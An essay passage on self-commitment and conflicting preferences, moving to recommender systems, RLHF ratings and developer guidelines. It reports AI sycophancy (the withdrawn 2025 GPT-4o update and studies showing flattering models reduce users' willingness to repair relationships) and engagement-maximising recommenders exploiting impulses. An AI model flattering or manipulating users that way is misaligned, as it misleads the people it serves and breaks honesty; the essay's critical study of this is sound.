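Even if Ana thought carefully before signing, that doesn't explain why one part of her life should have the right to bind another. The economist Thomas Schelling collected cases of this kind in the 1980s under the name "self-command". In one from his own childhood, he saw a film about a polar explorer and decided to toughen himself up by sleeping with too few blankets. He was warm when he decided this at bedtime, but he woke in the night freezing and furious, and resolved to put the blanket back. By the next bedtime he was warm again and thinking about the Antarctic, so he left it off.

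The warm boy got his way every night because he decided first, which gives him little claim to authority. If people could firmly bind themselves, anyone who decided first would have the same advantage.

Schelling also discussed a film of *Moby-Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to seal the wound. Ahab begs them to stop. Most viewers think the sailors are right to go on, and would think so even if he had left no instructions. The sailors seem justified because Ahab would otherwise die and will probably be glad afterwards. If so, an advance instruction would add to the justification but would not be the main part of it. A woman's earlier wish to avoid anaesthesia in labour lacks this support, because granting her later request for it would not put her life at similar risk.

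In a self-binding directive, a person states while well that she wants treatment during a future episode of mental illness even if she refuses it at the time. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in the United Kingdom who said they had bipolar disorder. Of these, 82% endorsed the idea, and most of them explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Another 12% rejected it, some because they had practical worries or thought it could violate their human rights, and others because they considered their thinking during an episode valid too.

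The result is a good reason to make such directives available to people who want them. It is weaker evidence about whose view should prevail, because most respondents were probably well when they answered, which put them in a similar position to the warm boy. But unlike him, many had been through several episodes and had seen what they did in them. They were describing a failure of judgement as well as a change in what they wanted.

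Ana can't say the same about paydays, because she reasons well in the shop. She needs a different argument to show that her January self has the right to bind her payday self.

### Keeping a plan without a contract

DesRoches's account of "resolute choice" provides one, and it appeals to what she wants on payday itself. He compares three ways Joe, who is committed to his health, could deal with the cake in the cafeteria. A myopic Joe plans to eat fruit but takes the cake when he sees it. A sophisticated Joe knows this will happen, so he drinks a litre of water beforehand to dull his craving. A resolute Joe plans to eat fruit and keeps to his plan. DesRoches thinks the resolute Joe does best, because he gets the fruit without the discomfort of drinking all that water.

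The philosopher David Gauthier, whom DesRoches follows, argued that someone who gives in to every immediate preference does worse even by the standards she has while she is tempted. Ana's numbers from the present-bias example (8 for giving, 7 for spending and a weight of 0.6 on anything later) illustrate this. Suppose it is payday, and she compares plans for today and the next eleven paydays:

| Plan | Value to Ana on payday |
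|---|---|
| Spend every time | 7 + 11 × 4.2 = 53.2 |
| Give every time | 12 × 4.8 = 57.6 |
| Spend today and give every other time | 7 + 11 × 4.8 = 59.8 |

Even when Ana is holding the coat in the shop, she would rather give every time than spend every time. She would most like to make an exception just for today. But she will want the same exception next month, and if she always grants it, she will spend every time, which is the plan she likes least of the three. If she sees today's choice as a choice between habits, she has a reason to give even if her January self has no special authority.

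The argument also allows exceptions for temptations stronger than what Gauthier calls a "threshold of immediacy". Ana should give in only if, at that moment, she would accept giving in to every temptation of the same strength. Buying a coat worth *s* every payday would give her *s* + 11 × 0.6*s* = 7.6*s* over the year, which is more than 57.6 once *s* is above about 7.6. So she shouldn't buy an ordinary coat, but could buy one if somebody had stolen hers in a cold February.

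DesRoches describes other cases in which Joe can reasonably eat cake. Joe's plan may allow it, since someone who eats fruit at 99 meals out of 100 is still eating healthily. He may also decide that he no longer cares so much about his health, in which case nothing obliges him to keep to the old plan. An unbreakable contract would stop him from eating the cake whether he had changed his mind or lapsed, which is an argument against making commitments too strong in the strong-commitment world.

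Resolute choice works only if Joe can do it. Ana has been trying for years. If she can't, the comparison between the litre of water and no litre of water doesn't matter, and a standing order is the best she can do. The argument also depends on numbers that nobody has observed. Giving may be worth 5 to Ana and the coat 7, and she may merely picture distant coats poorly. In that case, when payday comes, she would rather spend twelve times than give twelve times, and being resolute would only make her keep to a mistake.

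### Choosing when to choose

Ana has to decide at some particular time whether to bind herself, and the timing matters. Hanson writes that people in far mode may like the thought of their ideals gaining more control, but when they take the concrete step of committing, near mode has more influence and makes them wary. This is probably true of many people who mean to sign something, but it weakens his own argument. If near mode is in charge when people decline a contract, their refusal shows which side was stronger at that moment and isn't neutral evidence of which side they want in charge.

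The strong-commitment proposal has the opposite bias. A question in January about what Ana would bind herself to in an imaginary world is extremely remote from the coat. Asking her which mood she would like to be in when she answers only starts the regress that Bernheim and Rangel described.

One way to reduce the bias is to offer Ana the form on payday, with the coat in front of her, and have it take effect the following month. If she were present-biased, she would sign, since she prefers giving on every payday except the current one. If she signed in January but refused in the shop, the January signature would look more like the result of a mood. The test is imperfect because next month's coat is still distant, so she would also sign if she pictured distant coats poorly.

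Asking her again after a year of giving would help with that, because by then she would know what it was like to go without the coats. The savings experiment came close to such a test. By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached their target date, and the owners of 109 left the money in when they could have taken it out. This is weak evidence that people who have tried commitment want more of it, because so many accounts held only $2, which is hardly worth a trip to the bank. The six savers who had reached a target amount are more convincing evidence. All of them put the money into a new locked account, even though some had saved enough to earn higher interest elsewhere.

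Scott Alexander reports a similar experience with charity in Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against The "Other People's Money" Argument Against Aid* (2026). He used to think he should donate but almost never did. Then he took the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise, usually to give a tenth of one's income. He says he is now happier with his choices at every moment except when he clicks the donate button. No court would enforce the pledge, and if he broke it he would mainly lose some self-respect and perhaps some reputation. Ana might find that enough, though Hanson could point out that such a promise also earns admiration.

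Alexander's count of happy moments overwhelmingly favours the pledge, but a count alone can't settle the matter, since the freezing boy may have been awake for only ten minutes a night.

### Binding everyone

People also vote for laws that make them do what they don't do on their own. Between 60% and 90% of Americans support some of the more popular foreign aid programmes, depending on the programme and the wording of the question, and Alexander asks why these supporters don't simply donate. A tax of $100 on everyone costs each supporter $100 too, which counts against the common explanation that they like being generous with other people's money. If supporters hold 80% of the country's wealth, making the others pay adds only a quarter to what supporters could raise themselves, and they lose the freedom to choose where their money goes.

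Hanson's point about how little a single vote costs the voter suggests a different answer. Suppose Ana's vote has one chance in a million of deciding whether she pays a $1,000 tax. Voting yes then costs her a tenth of a cent on average and lets her feel generous. A majority could vote for the tax even if every one of them would hate it. In his 2003 message, Hanson wrote that shared ideals might govern more of life as a democracy controlled more of it, unless competition with other countries held those ideals back. He called this "a more totalitarian democracy" and listed it as one way humanity might end its hypocrisy.

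Alexander doubts that the low stakes of a single vote explain everything. If they did, voters would approve every small tax for a charitable purpose, but they reject many. The results mostly match what people's stated opinions and the size of the tax would predict. He admits that a more complicated theory of signalling could also fit these results, but it would be almost impossible to distinguish from the theory that people mean what they say.

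An assurance contract, which binds the people who sign it only if enough others sign, would separate the two theories better than a vote can. Suppose a ship full of food would end a famine and costs $5 million, and 50,000 people would each pay $100 if they were sure the rest would too. Under an assurance contract, nobody pays until all 50,000 have signed, so no one risks wasting $100 on a ship that never gets fully funded. The contract takes nothing from people who don't want to join, as a tax would. Signing it also has a real chance of costing the signer money, which casting a vote does not.

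Few people would sign in practice. Alexander illustrates why with a contract under which everyone gives 5% of their income to the American military once 90% of the population has signed. He expects it to fail even among people who want an army, because some would never hear of it, some would keep putting it off, and others would misunderstand it or be living from one pay cheque to the next. He suspects that countries tax people for defence partly to avoid these difficulties, and that the same reasoning could apply to aid.

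In a strong-commitment world, most of these obstacles would disappear. Everybody would hear about the contract and could sign it with a word. Anyone who still declined would do so because they didn't want to pay, or because they hoped enough others would. Those who didn't want to pay show why binding oneself differs from binding everyone. If 80% of a country would bind themselves to give, this shows what the 80% value, but it doesn't support the claim that the other 20% secretly value giving too. Anyone who wants to tax the 20% needs some other justification, such as what the recipients need.

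Alexander suggests a compromise that would let the minority opt out. The government would give aid by default, and anyone could get their share back by ticking a box on the tax form. Beside the box, the form would state how much preventable death and suffering would result. He predicts that only 10% to 40% of voters would tick it, about as many as say they oppose aid. That could mean that most people want to give once giving is easy, or only that people tend to leave boxes unticked, especially when the form says that ticking one will lead to deaths. A fairer trial would give half the population Alexander's form and the other half a form with a box to tick if they wanted to give, with the same facts on both. If 70% gave with the first form and 15% with the second, then for more than half of the population, giving would depend on the design of the form.

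## What do existing AI systems do when choices and ideals conflict?

Whether Ana gives may depend on which box a form asks her to tick. Her choices of videos, posts and adverts also depend on layout and mood, and recommender systems learn from those choices what to show her. Most of these systems rank items by how likely she is to click or keep watching. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, describes the engagement figures that platforms track as revealed preferences added together. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, object that such systems predict clicks while their designers hope to identify preferences. A few researchers have tried aiming at people's considered wishes instead.

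### The host who keeps refilling the bowl

A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps without meaning to. Her host concludes that she loves crisps and refills the bowl, but she was hoping he would take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to explain how a platform designed only to make its users happy could still make them worse off.

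In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to her impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account how long her impulsive self will probably keep her there.

Suppose each item is worth *v* to her reflective self while it stays interested, and the time would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*, and the item hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*. The expected net value of a visit is

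(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

and the expected number of items is

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items she watches while she is still interested, and the second covers the ones she watches after she would rather have stopped. Suppose Ana watches clothing videos, with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, so that each video she wants gains her 0.5 and each extra one costs her 1:

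| The platform's videos | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Length of visit | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More tempting | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Even more tempting | 10 | 6 | She stops visiting | 0 |

A platform that measures only how long a user stays can't distinguish more interesting videos from more tempting ones. If it keeps making the videos more tempting, her visits get longer until they are worth nothing to her, and beyond that point she abruptly quits.

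Temptation can sometimes benefit her, because a joke that keeps her watching may also improve the video. Suppose *v* is 1.5 + 0.4*p* instead of 1.5, so that it rises with temptation. The value of a visit to her then peaks at 6, when *p* is 0.5 and she watches 11 videos. A platform that maximised viewing would keep raising temptation until she watched between 18 and 19 videos and gained nothing from the visit.

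In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without giving evidence, that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones. This assumption is much like the long-run criterion in economics. The model also suggests that if the reflective self decides whether to open the app, the number of times Ana comes back is a better guide to what she values than the number of minutes she stays. But people also open apps on impulse, so counting visits would only help somewhat.

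### Asking users what they want to see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a timeline that showed the newest posts first. In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. But that ranking did not serve the preferences users stated when asked about individual posts, particularly political ones. It also showed them more emotionally charged posts than one would expect from those preferences or from their choices of whom to follow.

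Ranking posts by stated preferences might also have a drawback, since Milli and colleagues found that it could show people more material that reinforces what they already believe. A user might sincerely want to see such posts and also think she ought to hear the other side. Her opinion of a particular post is more like Ana saying in the shop whether she wants this coat than like Ana's January promise.

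In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders, one based on people's actual preferences and one based on the preferences they would ideally like to have. They compared the two in a preregistered experiment with 6,488 participants. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and were more likely to think they had spent their time well.

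Clicks didn't collapse when recommendations were based on people's ideals, which suggests that the ideals weren't only for show, although the two sets of recommendations may have overlapped. The feeling of time well spent is weaker evidence. Someone who has just said she would like to read more history may approve of history recommendations because they match what she said. It would be more convincing if people chose the ideal-based recommender again months later, when nobody was asking about their ideals.

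### Learning from hasty clicks

People scroll quickly, and haste can affect what an algorithm learns from them. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a randomly chosen name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes, while others had five minutes and a clock that displayed milliseconds. Participants were more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, by 1.4 percentage points when unhurried and 3.1 points when hurried.

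The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others on average, and the second ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, fits the theory less well. Neither hurried nor unhurried participants showed a statistically significant preference for their own group, and the estimated preference was slightly smaller for the hurried ones (0.5 points against 0.8). Yet the algorithm trained on hurried choices again showed more bias (3.3 places against 1.9). Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many choices, so it can reveal a bias that is hard to detect in the choices themselves. That explains how both algorithms could be biased, but not why the bias was larger in the one trained on hurried choices, which themselves showed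 slightly less bias. This mismatch may be partly due to chance.

They also examined two Facebook algorithms. The News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll past with little thought, while "People You May Know" suggests new friends, whom people choose more carefully. In the United States, 662 users rated how much they wanted to see the posts in their feed. The News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race above other friends' posts that the user wanted to see just as much. The researchers checked the friend suggestions for 436 of these users and found no such bias. They found the same pattern in India with Hindus and Muslims.

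The two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them, so the comparison is only suggestive. The users could also have exaggerated their interest in posts by friends of other races to make a good impression, but they didn't know the study was about race. None of the 50 users asked to guess its purpose mentioned race.

In the laboratory games, rushing people did not reliably make them more or less generous, and these results do not require that it does. A hurried person may give more weight to whatever catches her eye, such as a name. A platform could reduce the problem by counting a written reply for more than a pause in scrolling. For Ana, it could give more weight to a purchase she had thought about for a week than to one she made on her way home.

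### How ratings train a chatbot

Chatbots learn partly from people's opinions of their answers, which seems closer to asking what people value. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators typically compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices by scoring each answer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well.

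The Bradley–Terry formula is a common way to turn choices into scores. It applies the noisy but rational model of Ana to a crowd. If three-quarters of annotators choose answer A over answer B, the odds are 3 to 1, so A's score should be ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. The gap is the same whether the annotators thought A was kinder, liked its length, or clicked the answer on the left because they were bored. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that RLHF treats deep moral commitments and surface-level preferences alike.

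Some ratings may not reflect any preference at all. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the same annotator had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs from the PRISM dataset, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100.

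In another dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful requests were. Among 281 pairs of ratings for requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator had given the same exchange clearly different scores. They judged that 25 were "non-attitudes", meaning that the annotator had no opinion and answered because the task required it. In 14 cases, the annotator had probably constructed a preference on the spot. For instance, someone gave a score of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases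 looked like task mistakes, and only one looked like a genuine opinion that hadn't settled. These counts cover only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes.

A developer could respond by relying on the more consistent annotators. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent ones from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But someone who rates almost everything close to 100 will look consistent even if she hasn't thought about her ratings, so the filter may partly select for strictness. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

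Collecting more ratings will average out random errors. An annotator who chooses A in three contexts out of four may have a real but weak preference for A, which a reward model can reasonably learn. But when the rating depends on wording or presentation, a larger dataset collected in the same way would contain the same bias.

### Rewarding flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, its longer explanation, reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.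 The small group of users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of such flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

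The guest eating from the bowl of crisps knows that they are crisps, but someone who reads in a chatbot's reply that she was right to stop speaking to her sister may think she is getting sound advice. Her high rating would then be misinformed, like reaching for the glass of bleach, and even people who trust choices over ideals could discount it. Researchers could test whether people want flattery itself by telling them which chatbot tends to side with the user and then letting them choose one. Some people would presumably still choose the flattering one, at least after a bad day.

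### Teaching an algorithm by refusing

Ana could try to train a recommender herself by ignoring what tempts her. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile. In Shirali's model, her reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive self decides how long she spends on it. The algorithm maximises engagement and uses her responses to guess what sort of user she is.

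Suppose an app can show Ana charity appeals, worth 8 to her reflective self, or coats, worth 7. If enough other users prefer coats, the app will show her coats by default, and she can change this only by turning them down, which loses her 7 each time. She will do this only if she looks more than 8/(8 − 7) = 8 interactions ahead. If coats were worth only 4 to her, the threshold would be 8/(8 − 4) = 2 interactions. So training the algorithm takes the most foresight when the options are close in value.

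A "not interested" button makes this easier because it gives the algorithm a signal separate from how she spends her time. Suppose coats hold her attention twice as long as appeals do, and pressing the button takes 0.5 units of effort. By Shirali's formula, she then has to look only 5 interactions ahead. These theoretical results assume that she knows what each item is worth to her and that the algorithm has accurate information about how users behave. The model also assumes that her reflective self makes every refusal, which is probably optimistic for Ana on payday.

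### Guided reflection

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to help people work out their preferences before a system learned them. In one study, 21 participants watched a simulated farm worker gather apples near other people's orchards and judged whether it was behaving respectfully. They explained their judgements of a few examples to a chatbot. The chatbot guessed which features mattered to them and suggested others they might consider. Participants then said whether they agreed. A language model used the conversation to predict their judgements of new examples. A second study, with nine participants, used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

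| How the system learned each person's judgements | Respect on the farm | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Examples and guided reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations without the reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's own judgements | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's judgements | 48% | 77% |

The farm figures are balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of judgement equal weight, so guessing would score about 50%. Reflection improved the predictions in both studies and needed only four to six examples per person, but in the driving study a simple network with 30 examples did considerably better. Training on everyone's judgements was useless for predicting judgements about respect, because people disagreed a lot about it.

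The improvement is also hard to interpret because participants judged the test examples after their conversation with the chatbot, and several had changed their definition of respect because of its suggestions. The system may have predicted their judgments better partly because they had adopted its ideas. Blair and colleagues regard these changes as refinements, and some probably were. To separate learning a person's values from changing them, researchers could also have participants judge the examples before the conversation, and randomly vary which features the chatbot suggests. If participants came to care about whichever features it mentioned, much of what the system seemed to learn about their values would have come from its own suggestions.

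### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidelines for how their models should treat people's immediate wishes. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is. People may rely on Claude for work they can't do themselves, but Claude should consider whether they would endorse that reliance "on reflection". Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

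OpenAI writes in its Model Spec that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In a late 2025 revision, the company also tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional dependence on the assistant.

Both companies therefore reject momentary approval as the only goal. Their documents describe what they intend, but training can produce something else, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update shows. The documents also leave Ana's case largely open. If she asks a chatbot to help her choose a coat on payday, respect for her decision favours helping, and concern for what she would endorse on reflection favours mentioning her promise. The chatbot could briefly do both. The decision would be harder if she asked it never to mention the promise again.

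### Does asking about ideals change them?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that asking people about their preferences is an intervention, because people partly form preferences while answering. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain sort of person, and abstract values. They want designers to limit how AI systems change all four kinds over time.

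Kanwal and Tran propose several limits, including reflective endorsement, which means a system should act only in ways the person would not seriously regret, judging from the preferences she ends up with. This would count against an app that kept Ana watching videos she later wished she had skipped. On its own, it would also allow an app that made her love those videos, just as brainwashing can make its victim grateful. They therefore combine it with other limits, including one on manipulation. Their paper sketches the idea but doesn't test it with an experiment, and somebody would still have to decide how much change in a person's preferences is too much.

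Refusing to influence anyone doesn't solve the problem either. Kanwal and Tran discuss a cautious rule by Carroll and colleagues, which lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always passes, but in realistic cases little else might. An assistant that followed the rule could hardly tell Ana about a better charity, because she might have preferences under which she would rather not know.

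Hanson worries that questions about ideals merely put people into far mode. The replications make it unlikely that thinking about a distant date makes people think abstractly, but a general question can still bring out different answers from a question about a particular evening. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave, they found that 49% mentioned truthfulness and no more than a quarter mentioned any other value. Some of those who mentioned truthfulness wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Respondents typically spent 13 minutes on a survey of about 20 questions, and the researchers call the answers "top of mind" preferences, so asking people for principles doesn't guarantee that they will reflect.

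Edelman suggests more concrete questions. He thinks people's values affect what they look for as well as what they choose. Someone who values being open with friends should be able to name recent moments when she could have been open, including some she let pass. An interviewer could ask Ana what chances to give she noticed last week. If she can remember several and explain why she passed them up, she at least thinks about her ideal in daily life, but if she can remember none, she may think about it only in January.

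Edelman would also ask Ana whether she would be glad to have a clone do her giving for her. If she would, she mainly wants hungry people to have food, and an assistant could offer to set up the standing order. If she would feel a loss, she also wants to be someone who gives, and the assistant could show her a few appeals each month and let her choose. Edelman's paper is a draft, and he doubts that such interviews could yet work on the scale that recommender systems need. They would also favour people who are good at talking about themselves.
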